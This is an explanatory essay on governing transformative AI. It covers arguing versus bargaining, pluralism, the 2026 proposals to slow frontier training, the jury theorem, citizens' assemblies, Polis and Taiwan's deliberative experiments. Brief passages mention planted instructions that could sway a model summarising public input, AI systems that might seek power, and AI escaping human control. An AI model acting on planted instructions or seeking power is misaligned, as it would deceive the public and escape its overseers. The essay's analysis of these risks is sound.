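# Dialogue, deliberation and pluralism in governing transformative AI, and when good-faith negotiation fails

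## What deliberation, pluralism and good-faith negotiation mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about who should guide its arrival, and how. Some want people and institutions with conflicting values to reason together towards decisions they can all accept. Others argue that powerful rivals, especially states, stay within limits only when someone can force them to, so talk achieves little without deterrence or enforcement. Earlier writers had the same disagreement about constitutions, wages and weapons, and most of the terms used in the AI debate come from them.

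### One decision and four ways to settle it

In 2026 the dispute extended to a practical question, whether to slow the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a set level of capability. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the industry should slow down without stopping. His company had already delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days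 before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. The same day OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in *People must remain in control of the future* that "society must answer" the larger question of how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence.

A society could answer that question through deliberation, collective discussion in which people give reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Legislators, engineers and members of the public would hear the evidence on, say, whether safety research needs six more weeks or many more years, and some of them would leave with a different view. The political theorist Jon Elster, in his *Introduction* (2012) to a collection on deliberative democracy, describes the idea as decision by discussion among free and equal citizens, which transforms their preferences instead of only adding them up, as other procedures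 do. He traces it to Athens in the fifth century BC, where people were already dismissing discussion as sophistry.

Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986) describes a family of theories in which the decisive political act is the secret ballot, and politics aims for the best compromise between fixed and opposed private interests. Congress could pass Amodei's waiting period by adding up votes in this way, without any member listening to another. The abbé Sieyès, in the French constituent assembly of 1789, thought it absurd to form a national will like that. He believed representatives met to propose, listen and change their minds.

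Bargaining means reaching terms through offers, concessions and threats, with each side's aims taken as given. For example, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches. Force means acting without the other side's consent, as when a government shuts down a training run or a state sabotages a rival's data centre. A threat of force is still bargaining, because it leaves the rival a choice that force itself would remove. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a lecture outline from the University of California, San Diego, draws this distinction by treating bargaining as influence over what the other side expects, and threats and promises as conditional commitments.

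Real decisions often combine several of these. A legislature may discuss a bill, trade amendments and then vote, and if the bill lets an agency block dangerous training runs, as Amodei proposes, the result is backed by force. People can also reason together about whether to use force. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, take the decision to go to war as their example. People expected a justification, and the two observe that nobody seriously proposed to settle the question by trading votes or by referendum.

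The slowdowns of 2026 don't fit any of the four methods well, because each company decided on its own. Anthropic moved its own date. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei argues for a law because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, as Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If they are right, a slowdown of any significant length has to be a joint decision, and it matters a lot which of the four methods produces it.

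### Arguing and bargaining

Elster's distinction between arguing and bargaining is the most useful one here. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a chapter from 1995, he says that people who want to reach an agreement can argue, by trying to persuade each other with reasons, or bargain, by exchanging threats and promises. Someone who argues claims that a statement is valid, and evidence can defeat that claim. Bargainers claim to be credible instead, so the sensible response to a threat is to ask whether the speaker would carry it out. Eriksen adds in *Explicating Social Action* (2009) that force is latently present in all bargaining as Elster understands it, because the outcome depends on the resources each party could use outside the negotiation.

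Almost every negotiation mixes bargaining with argument. Wage talks are close to pure bargaining, but Elster points out that unions and employers spend much of their time discussing the firm's finances, pay in other occupations and the likely rate of inflation. These are factual questions, which they cannot settle by bargaining. Delegates to constitutional conventions face a strong demand for impartial reasons because they are writing rules for an indefinite future, but threats can still shape their debates. At Philadelphia in 1787, states threatened to leave the Union if they did not get their way on slavery, and the threat worked. In Paris two years later, the assembly debated first under the threat of royal troops and then under pressure from the crowd.

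Talks between the United States and China about slowing AI would show the same mixture, and the facts in dispute would affect the terms. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It infers that a slower America would also leave China less to copy, so the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary, because getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. These views conflict less than they seem to, since a lead could survive a slowdown and still be far too short for the safety work Lifland has in mind. But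 an American negotiator who accepted ChinaTalk's argument would need less from Beijing, and could hold out for more, than one who accepted Lifland's. Persuasion about the facts could therefore change the bargaining position without any offer or threat.

The two modes also mix when speakers disguise one as the other. Elster notes that negotiators like to present threats as warnings. Suppose an AI company tells a legislature that strict rules will drive research abroad. If the company is predicting what others will do, this is a warning, and economists can check it. If it means that it will leave itself, it is making a threat phrased as a forecast. People present their interests as principles in the same way. Elster assumes, for the sake of the analysis, that everyone is rational and self-interested, and then asks why such people would argue at all. Part of his answer is what he calls the civilizing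 force of hypocrisy. Damele, in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*, quotes him as saying that self-interested speakers may be "forced or induced" to talk in impartial terms. A company that wants rules because they would hold back its competitors has to defend them on grounds of public safety, and other people can then hold it to those grounds.

Eriksen thinks this overstates how much self-interest explains. He argues that we don't know anyone's real motives for certain, and that bargaining is as hard to identify from outside as arguing, so theorists shouldn't presume either. His example is the property owners who opposed votes for the poor in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The property requirement favoured them, but many probably also believed that only property made a voter independent. Elster admits that his assumption is unrealistic,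 and cites Tocqueville's remark that political parties are good at acquiring sincere convictions that suit their current interests. It seems wise not to presume AI executives' motives either. A waiting period for every laboratory might suit Anthropic commercially, and Amodei might also fully believe his case for it.

An audience encourages people to use impartial language, but it also makes them reluctant to change their minds. The Philadelphia convention met in secret, and James Madison later explained that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stick to their positions.

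### Two things called pluralism

Writers on AI use "pluralism" to mean either a view about values or a distribution of power. Value pluralism is the view that reasonable people hold lasting, conflicting values, and that no single ranking settles the conflict. Disagreement over slowing AI development is an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Any delay to AI may have costs of that kind. People who reason well can weigh those costs against the danger of losing control of AI systems and still disagree after a long discussion.

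Plural power means that many actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. It would end if one company or state gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. OpenAI appeals to plural power when it says that competition between developers helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument does not depend on people having different values.

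A person can accept value pluralism without wanting power divided, and vice versa. Someone who accepts it may conclude that a single strong authority should control the most advanced AI, because people will never agree and somebody has to keep the peace and protect their different ways of life. Someone else may be certain that there is one correct ranking of values and still want power divided, because he does not trust any ruler to follow it. The American founders reasoned partly in this second way. Elster reports that they generally assumed that everyone they were designing institutions for was self-interested, in line with David Hume's maxim that in politics one should treat every man as a knave. He adds that they probably did so out of prudence, not because they believed it.

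The distinction between plural power and value pluralism matters because they affect the slowdown differently. Under plural power, competition stops one developer from dominating, but it also puts any developer that slows down alone at a disadvantage. To address this, OpenAI proposes that companies keep competing while they agree on common safety standards. Value pluralism doesn't create that disadvantage, although it does make the content of those standards harder to agree on.

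### Good faith and escalation

Negotiating in good faith means intending to reach an agreement if acceptable terms exist, and to keep it. A union that conceals the lowest wage it would accept and threatens a strike may still be negotiating in good faith. An employer who has decided in advance to refuse every offer is not negotiating in good faith, even if the meetings are courteous, and neither is one who plans to break any agreement he signs. Because good faith is an intention, other people have to infer it from conduct, as courts must where the law requires parties to negotiate.

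Whether a negotiation succeeds is poor evidence of whether the parties acted in good faith. Two governments may sincerely want to slow AI down and still fail to agree, because no settlement exists that both prefer to continuing development, or because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep its word once it has grown stronger. A government that is behind may sign a treaty limiting AI training because the pause gives it time to catch up, while planning to cheat from the start. That treaty might still hold if verification (ways to check whether the other side is keeping an agreement) made cheating too risky.

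The slowdown proposals raised doubts of this kind almost at once. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its pause had happened, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blog acknowledges that Anthropic's share-listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, disclosed a delay of more than a month, and in its view the schedule did change. Even so, outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest pause from a staged one.

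Escalation is a step that raises the stakes of a conflict or intensifies the means used in it, from trade sanctions to sabotage to war. It is easily confused with bad faith. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then to try very hard for a deal. He would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race. He would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down. This plan includes escalation but could be entirely sincere. Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping American export controls in place, which is also compatible with wanting an agreement. Chinese officials may doubt the sincerity of either proposal. A negotiator can also act in bad faith without escalating, for example by stalling for years.

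### Why AI makes the question pressing

Slow procedures are poorly suited to AI. Amodei wrote in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while policy "moves very slowly", as Axios quoted him in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he thought that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Only a few companies train models at the frontier, so a few executives can make choices that affect everyone. ChinaTalk estimates that the two leading states are little more than half a year apart, which gives each a reason to fear delay. Some of the choices may also be harder to reverse than ordinary laws, which a parliament can repeal. OpenAI warns that a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be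 beyond human control, which would be a case of lock-in, a choice or distribution of power that later generations cannot undo.

There are four competing positions on how to govern transformative AI. The first is to give the public a real part in the decisions, for instance through mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. The second is to preserve many values and many centres of power through the transition. The third is to put off irreversible choices until people have had time to reflect, and the fourth is to rely on power, deterrence and enforcement. Much of the disagreement is about whether deliberation improves judgement and whether the powerful act on its results, why rivals fail to reach settlements that would leave both better off, how an outsider can tell sincere talks from stalling, and what states and AI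 companies have been willing to agree to so far.

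## The case for letting the public deliberate on AI

People who want the public to help decide how AI develops usually give one of two reasons. Some appeal to legitimacy, because rules about frontier AI will bind people who had no say in them. Others appeal to knowledge, and expect a large and varied group to make fewer mistakes than a handful of executives and officials. Someone can accept either reason and reject the other.

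### Legitimacy and knowledge

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the argument from legitimacy its best-known form. He argued that a rule binds people fairly only if everyone it affects could accept it in a reasoned discussion, where nobody is threatened or excluded and only the better argument counts. Under Amodei's proposed law on waiting periods, for example, a patient hoping for a faster cure would bear part of the burden of the delay. Even with a majority in Congress, the law's supporters would need reasons she could accept to meet Habermas's test. An official could try to work out those reasons alone, but he may guess wrongly about people unlike himself, and a real discussion is the obvious way to check.

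Only some decisions need public deliberation. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the moral case for handing a decision to the public is stronger when the decision burdens outsiders, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of involving the public. One of their examples is how safe an increasingly capable model must be before its developer releases it.

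A more practical version of the argument starts from distrust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, and that their trust in the federal government and in technology executives has fallen sharply. Rose, who works at IBM, expects that consulting the public would ease anxiety and boost adoption. Perhaps it would, but Habermas is concerned with whether people would accept a rule after hearing the arguments, and a good advertising campaign can get them to accept even a rule they would then reject.

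The political theorist Hélène Landemore is the best-known defender of the argument from knowledge. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) draws on her work to describe how democratic procedures bring together different kinds of knowledge scattered across many people, so that they correct each other and raise new reasons. Suppose a company is deciding how its chatbot should treat teenagers. Its engineers know how often the safety filter fails. A school nurse may know which failures do lasting harm, and a parent may know that children get round the age check by borrowing a phone. Another engineer would add less than the nurse or the parent, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

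### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet gave this argument some mathematical support in 1785. In his theorem, a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is better than any of its members. For any odd number of voters *n*, the probability is

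$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | about 75% | about 25% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

A large group of voters is nearly always right if its members individually do slightly better than a coin toss, and nearly always wrong if they do slightly worse.

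Correlated errors weaken the result. Suppose that half the time a shared influence, such as a slanted briefing, leads all 101 voters to the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. The other half of the time they judge independently. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only about 79% of the time, and adding voters can't raise that above 80%. Diversity matters to Landemore's argument partly because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake.

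In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' competence and independence are in tension. For instance, a good briefing makes each voter more competent but also exposes all of them to the same errors. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises. Their criticism does not undermine the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

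Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the theorem also assumes one of the options is objectively correct. There is a correct answer to whether 60 days is long enough for testers to find a dangerous flaw in a model, but if value pluralism is right, there may not be one to whether a smaller risk of losing control of AI is worth a later cure. The theorem doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, so the case for asking the public about them has to rest on legitimacy.

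### How a mini-public works

A mini-public starts with a population and a question, which Ovadya and colleagues call the remit. "Should developers have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, and if so, how long?" would be a workable remit, and "What should we do about AI?" probably would not. The government or company that sponsors the process often hires an outside body to run it, which makes it harder for the sponsor to steer the result.

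The organisers then choose the members by lot. They typically invite many people at random and draw the final group from those who accept, so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Without that second draw, confident people with free time would be over-represented. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) puts the usual size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people.

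The members first study a briefing, which ideally gives the best case on each side. They discuss it in small groups, where a facilitator keeps time and makes sure quieter people speak. The groups collect the questions they cannot answer and put them to experts. On the waiting period, they might ask a safety researcher how long testing takes and an economist what the delay would cost. After the experts answer and leave, the members return to their groups, draft recommendations and usually vote on them.

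According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, a panel of about 150 citizens from all 27 EU member states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life. AI was among the topics.

Some organisers combine a small group with a much larger one. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes an example from the London borough of Camden, where over 1,200 residents answered one question about social care. The organisers drew 41 of them by lot to work on the answers in three online sessions, then took the resulting ideas back to the rest of the borough before a final round with the 41. They also tried audio-only rooms, but several participants said they would have preferred to see each other.

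A mini-public satisfies Habermas's test only by proxy. If 150 people accept a rule after three months of study, that is decent evidence that others could accept it too. But the others have not heard the arguments and have to trust the lottery that chose the members and the briefing they received.

### How Polis maps agreement

Polis is an online platform for much larger groups. Over 18,000 people in Finland used it in a 2024 consultation run by Sitra, the national innovation agency, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). Participants write short statements, such as "Developers should notify the government before a very large training run", and anonymously vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They cannot reply to each other, which prevents most quarrels.

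The software records the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and sorts them into groups. The groups are based entirely on the votes, so nobody has to declare a party or an ideology. Organisers can then see which statements the groups disagree on and which have support in all of them.

Suppose 1,000 people take part and split into a group of 900 and a group of 100. In the large group 95% support one statement, as do 10% of the small group, for a total of 865 people. Another statement has the support of 75% of each group, or 750 people. The first statement is more divisive but would rank higher in a simple count. Polis's measure of consensus instead multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, which gives about 0.10 for the first statement and 0.56 for the second.

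The rule for combining opinions can determine the outcome, and people can't work out which rule to use from the opinions alone. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want the most powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they represent as a matrix with a row for every human being. They accept that any single decision requires a rule for combining the rows, but they take no firm position on which rule is right. Polis also records what people agree with but not why, so it is better at finding topics for a mini-public than at replacing one.

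### What an AI company would have to hand over

Anthropic has used Polis to collect principles for a model from a roughly representative group of Americans. It trained a research model on these principles and used one of them in a model it released. Whether this counts as democratic control depends on how much power the participants had. Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels framework to assess such cases. They modelled it on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes by stages from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

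| Level | What the public process does | What the company hands over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The company writes the rules. | Nothing |
| 1 | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. | A hearing, on a question and at a time of its own choosing |
| 2 | Participants write finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. | The drafting, and the freedom to ignore the result |
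| 3 | Participants write binding rules. | The veto, except where a rule proves infeasible or falls outside the remit |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically on a set condition, such as the planned release of a new model. | The choice of whether and when to ask |
| 5 | A system of public bodies, with checks and balances, decides when and how to hold such processes. | The whole area of decision, including the rules for making rules |

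A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can limit a commitment to a set period, such as two years. The slowdowns of 2026 were at level 0 because Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with public principles at level 1. The experiment would have reached level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them.

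A higher level is not always better, because a company may bind itself to a badly made decision. The framework therefore adds three groups of dimensions. Process quality covers whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they really deliberate, whether their decision is substantial enough to act on, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow it. Delegation covers whether the company has committed itself, can bind itself legally and technically, and has made room for the results in its operations. Trust covers whether people outside the company know about the process, take part in it and accept its legitimacy, and whether watchdogs monitor it.

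Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows why levels and dimensions have to be separate. Its Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only advise.

A company would have to give up much more under a binding process on the pace of AI than under one on how chatbots behave. If Anthropic let a citizens' panel decide when it may train its next model, and no competitor did the same, it would run the competitive risk that OpenAI complained of when it paused. Ovadya and colleagues reply that sharing power can harm a company less than forced regulation, an antitrust break-up or the loss of public trust. That may well be true for rules on persuasion, but it is harder to believe about pace, where a few months can decide who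 leads the market.

### Keeping AI out of the decision

Assemblies are small, and Polis users never talk to each other. Enríquez and colleagues think AI can help with both problems, as long as it supports citizens' deliberation and never decides for them. A language model could translate between participants, explain technical reports in plain words, prompt people to examine their own view before they read others', and sort thousands of comments. Adding a participant would then take more computing time rather than more of a paid facilitator's time. The researchers are happy for software to discover agreement by pointing out statements that people on both sides already support, but they are wary of software that generates agreement, because participants would skip the thinking that makes them willing to live with it.

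Lazar and Manuali, whom they cite in support, give further reasons for keeping language models away from formal decisions. A democratic procedure has to give the losers a reason to accept defeat. After a majority vote they can check the count, but if a model reads everyone's comments and writes the verdict, nobody can inspect how it reached the result. A second run may also produce a different text, and an interested party may have planted instructions to influence the model. Lazar and Manuali also reject the idea of AI deputies that predict how each citizen would vote, because citizens would miss the experience of meeting an opponent and changing their own minds.

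Summaries are less dangerous, but Lazar and Manuali warn that models pick up common views and miss the rare comment, which may be the best idea in a consultation or a warning from a minority the policy would hurt. Civil servants also make mistakes, but they can be held to account and their biases tend to cancel out. One model's bias would affect every consultation that used it, so in the terms of the jury theorem, its errors are correlated. Lazar and Manuali surveyed the experiments in mid-2024, so some of their complaints about summaries may be out of date, but their point about the losers doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

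They are also more sceptical than Enríquez and colleagues about the benefits. They suspect that most people's unwillingness to spend the time limits deliberation more than a lack of facilitators does. They add that the published experiments mostly have people discuss, like a jury, matters that do not directly concern them, and that almost any method would look good under those conditions. They would prefer to use AI in what Habermas calls the informal public sphere, the everyday discussion in which people learn about politics and form opinions.

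### Does the public know enough?

Few citizens could explain how a training run works, which might matter under the jury theorem. If a technical question misleads untrained people, each person's chance of answering correctly (*p*) could fall below one half, and a larger panel would then be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

Ovadya and colleagues agree that laypeople should not make technical decisions, just as they should not diagnose patients. But many decisions about AI are largely about values, and citizens' assemblies, given teaching and expert advice, have reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems. Experiments are needed to establish how much deliberation improves people's judgement. Experts also have no special authority over what other people should want. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains about a July 2026 statement on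 transformative AI by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates. The statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

This reply works less well when a question mixes facts and values. How long a slowdown should last depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are and how long safety research will take. ChinaTalk and Lifland disagree about that, and a panel of 150 citizens could not settle it. The panel could give a conditional answer, such as accepting a longer slowdown only if the American lead is likely to survive it, and leave specialists to estimate whether it would. Most people might accept that division of labour. One survey Rose cites found that Americans trust independent experts more than the government or the industry to address AI guardrails. But they may not want those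 experts to decide how much risk everyone should bear.

### Is deliberation too slow?

The EU panel took three months, about as long as the whole waiting period in Amodei's proposal. Enríquez and colleagues, who support deliberation, call it "inherently slow" and think that compressing it would destroy much of its value, because people need time to understand each other and change their minds. Others worry that democratic countries would fall behind undemocratic ones. Ovadya and colleagues answer that better processes need not be slow, and that governing AI democratically demonstrates the values the race is meant to protect, though this second point won't reassure people who expect to lose the race.

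Landemore proposes starting quickly and making corrections later. Within months, AI models would interview a large part of humanity through the chatbots people already use, and draft a short statement of what AI should and should never do. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions facilitated by AI. If time allowed, national assemblies and referendums would follow, and a global citizens' assembly would ratify, amend or replace the text. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, has similar hopes for assemblies.

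The quick first draft relies on AI in the way that worries Lazar and Manuali, since models would turn people's answers into the text. Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, that chatbot users may not be representative, and that models reflect values more extreme than those of the average person in many countries. She suggests using several models so that there is a record of where they differ, but a few companies with a stake in the result would still control them. It seems reasonable to treat such a draft as an agenda for the human discussions, because without them the exercise would only be a very large survey.

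Citizens can also deliberate before the emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do when something goes wrong, and that assemblies could later review whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, citizens could decide this year what kind of incident would justify halting a company's training runs, and a regulator could then order a halt within hours of such an incident. I think this is the best answer to the objection, though it only covers emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

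A slow process could still be useful if mistrust is the main obstacle to a slowdown. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but goes after the hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. Landemore and Tang think that companies and governments would likewise prefer a shared slowdown if they could trust each other. Evaluators brought in by the laboratories, who apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds, cannot give a rival government that assurance. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification plus a witness that all sides find credible, and they propose a citizens' assembly, independent of both laboratories and states, as that witness. The assembly would still depend on inspectors to learn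 what was happening inside the data centres. The stag hunt comparison also fails if either Washington or Beijing would rather win the race than share a slowdown.

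## The case for keeping many values and many centres of power

A rule passes Habermas's test if everyone bound by it could accept it after a fair discussion. Some rules about AI may never pass, because people can study the same briefing for three months, understand each other fully and still want opposite things. Several writers on AI regard such disagreement as the normal condition of society. They want institutions that let people live with it, and they want power to stay divided so that no side can impose its answer.

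### Society as a patchwork quilt

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes its central image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a very large quilt rather than to seeing something "true and deep" more clearly. In the paper, the patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the conventions, norms and institutions that hold them together. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind but do not speak for it.

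They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the claim that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They think this axiom underlies much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Such an AI would treat many present disagreements as errors that better thinking would remove.

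Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They cite research in which disagreements persisted after people had more education, information and time to think. These findings can't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions, but they do make it a poor guide to policy. Even if perfect discussion would eventually bring everyone to agree, Congress would have to vote on Amodei's waiting period long before then. People who do expect convergence, including supporters of a long reflection before irreversible choices, also have reason to preserve many ways of life, because nobody knows yet which values people would converge on.

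Shared rules can hold a society together without agreement on values because people follow them for different reasons. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she thinks the court is legitimate. Others comply because they benefit from a rule, or out of habit. Some obey only because the state makes them, as when the federal government enforced desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. A waiting period for AI developers could work the same way, with some companies complying because they believe in it and others because they fear the penalty.

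Leibo and colleagues go further than they need to when they say that norms of evidence are as much a product of culture as any other norms, and so don't assume convergence even on questions of fact. Later they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those rooted in incompatible values, a position that is much easier to defend. Whether testers can find a dangerous flaw within 60 days does not depend on local custom, and a treaty on AI would be useless if inspectors from two countries could not agree on what a data centre had been doing.

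### What AI systems would do differently

On this view, an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting, as people do, rather than follow one set of human values everywhere. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers and unacceptable from one for technical support. Models often receive only the text of a request. Their designers can't tell whether the user is in a library or a casino, so they choose behaviour bland enough for the strictest setting.

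Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. Contextual grounding means telling the system more about where it is and whom it serves. Community customisation lets groups shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Continual adaptation means the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after release. Polycentric governance divides decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with its own responsibilities. A religious school and a secular one could then use the same underlying model with different rules about what it discusses with pupils.

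The first principle clearly reduces privacy, as the researchers acknowledge. The second requires someone to set the limits. The researchers suggest that the developer of the underlying model maintain basic safety guardrails while others adapt the rest. This seems sensible, but it gives a few companies the final say over every adapted version unless a public body sets those guardrails.

Their proposal also connects value pluralism to having many centres of power. They expect some people and some AI systems to seek power, and think the worst danger is that one of them, or a close coalition, gains enough power to overwhelm everyone else. They would put more effort into monitoring and sanctions, and less into perfecting the motives of each AI system. They also think researchers have neglected two problems of collective action. Key actors may hesitate to begin a safety programme for fear that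 others won't join, and once it is running, each gains by contributing less and relying on the others. Both problems affect a voluntary slowdown among AI companies.

Social norms and institutions took a long time to develop, though. Leibo and colleagues describe institutions as tools that people developed by trial and error, which works only if society survives the errors. They accept that the arguments about human extinction carry weight. If a society has to get a decision right the first time, it can't rely entirely on adjusting its norms afterwards.

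### Plurality and the scam advertisements

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has tried to build the kind of institutions that Leibo and colleagues describe. In a talk at DeepMind, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang uses "Plurality" to mean technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. The Mandarin word for "digital" also means "plural". Tang offers Plurality as an alternative to the singularity, the idea of runaway technological growth. Tang hopes for many local AI systems instead of a single one that ends up managing everything.

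The main example began in March 2024, when Tang opened Facebook and saw an AI-generated scam in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared to give investment advice in Mandarin. Many such scams were defrauding people across Taiwan at the time, as Tang recalls in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). Tang considered regulating content unacceptable in the country with the freest internet in Asia.

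The digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what to do. Anyone could help set the agenda on Polis, and 447 people chosen to match the population then met online at 44 tables of about ten. AI software transcribed and facilitated the discussions, and language models combined the proposals. Tang says participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went any further. They proposed digital signatures for advertisements, platform liability for victims' full losses, and slower connections for platforms that refused to comply. The final package won over 85% support, and the legislature passed amendments within months. Tang, the source of these figures, says the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk.

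This was a fairly easy case, since hardly anyone defends fraud, though the assembly did well to find a remedy that didn't involve censorship. Taiwan's debate about same-sex marriage is a better example of managing a conflict of values. According to Tang, one side was arguing about the rights of two individuals and the other about kinship between their families, and Mandarin has separate words for the two. Taiwan legalised the union of the individuals without imposing kinship on the families, so neither side had to change its mind about what marriage is.

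### The 6-Pack of Care

Tang's proposal for governing AI adapts Joan Tronto's work on care ethics, which starts from people's needs and relationships rather than from general rules or total outcomes. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI*, which sets out the project's aims, calls the goal "horizontal alignment", in which AI systems and people cooperate with one another. Vertical alignment makes a single system loyal to its owner, so two perfectly loyal systems can still fight if their owners do.

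The first of the six parts is **attentiveness**, which means noticing what the people closest to a problem see but institutions miss. The text messages served this purpose, because victims know better than officials how a scam reached them.

**Responsibility** means deciding who must act on what people say, and getting them to commit in advance. Taiwan placed participation officers in every ministry to turn public input into workable rules. Tang suggests that an AI developer could promise beforehand to adopt a code of conduct written by a public assembly, provided the process met agreed standards. That would put the company at about level 2 of the Democracy Levels.

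**Competence** is about whether the system works, and whether it fails safely when it doesn't. Before trusting a new system with real tasks, engineers might run it in "shadow mode", where they record its decisions without acting on them. Tang counts security as part of competence, since a system that an attacker can hijack can't look after anyone. A signature scheme for advertisements would fail this requirement if fraudsters could forge the signatures.

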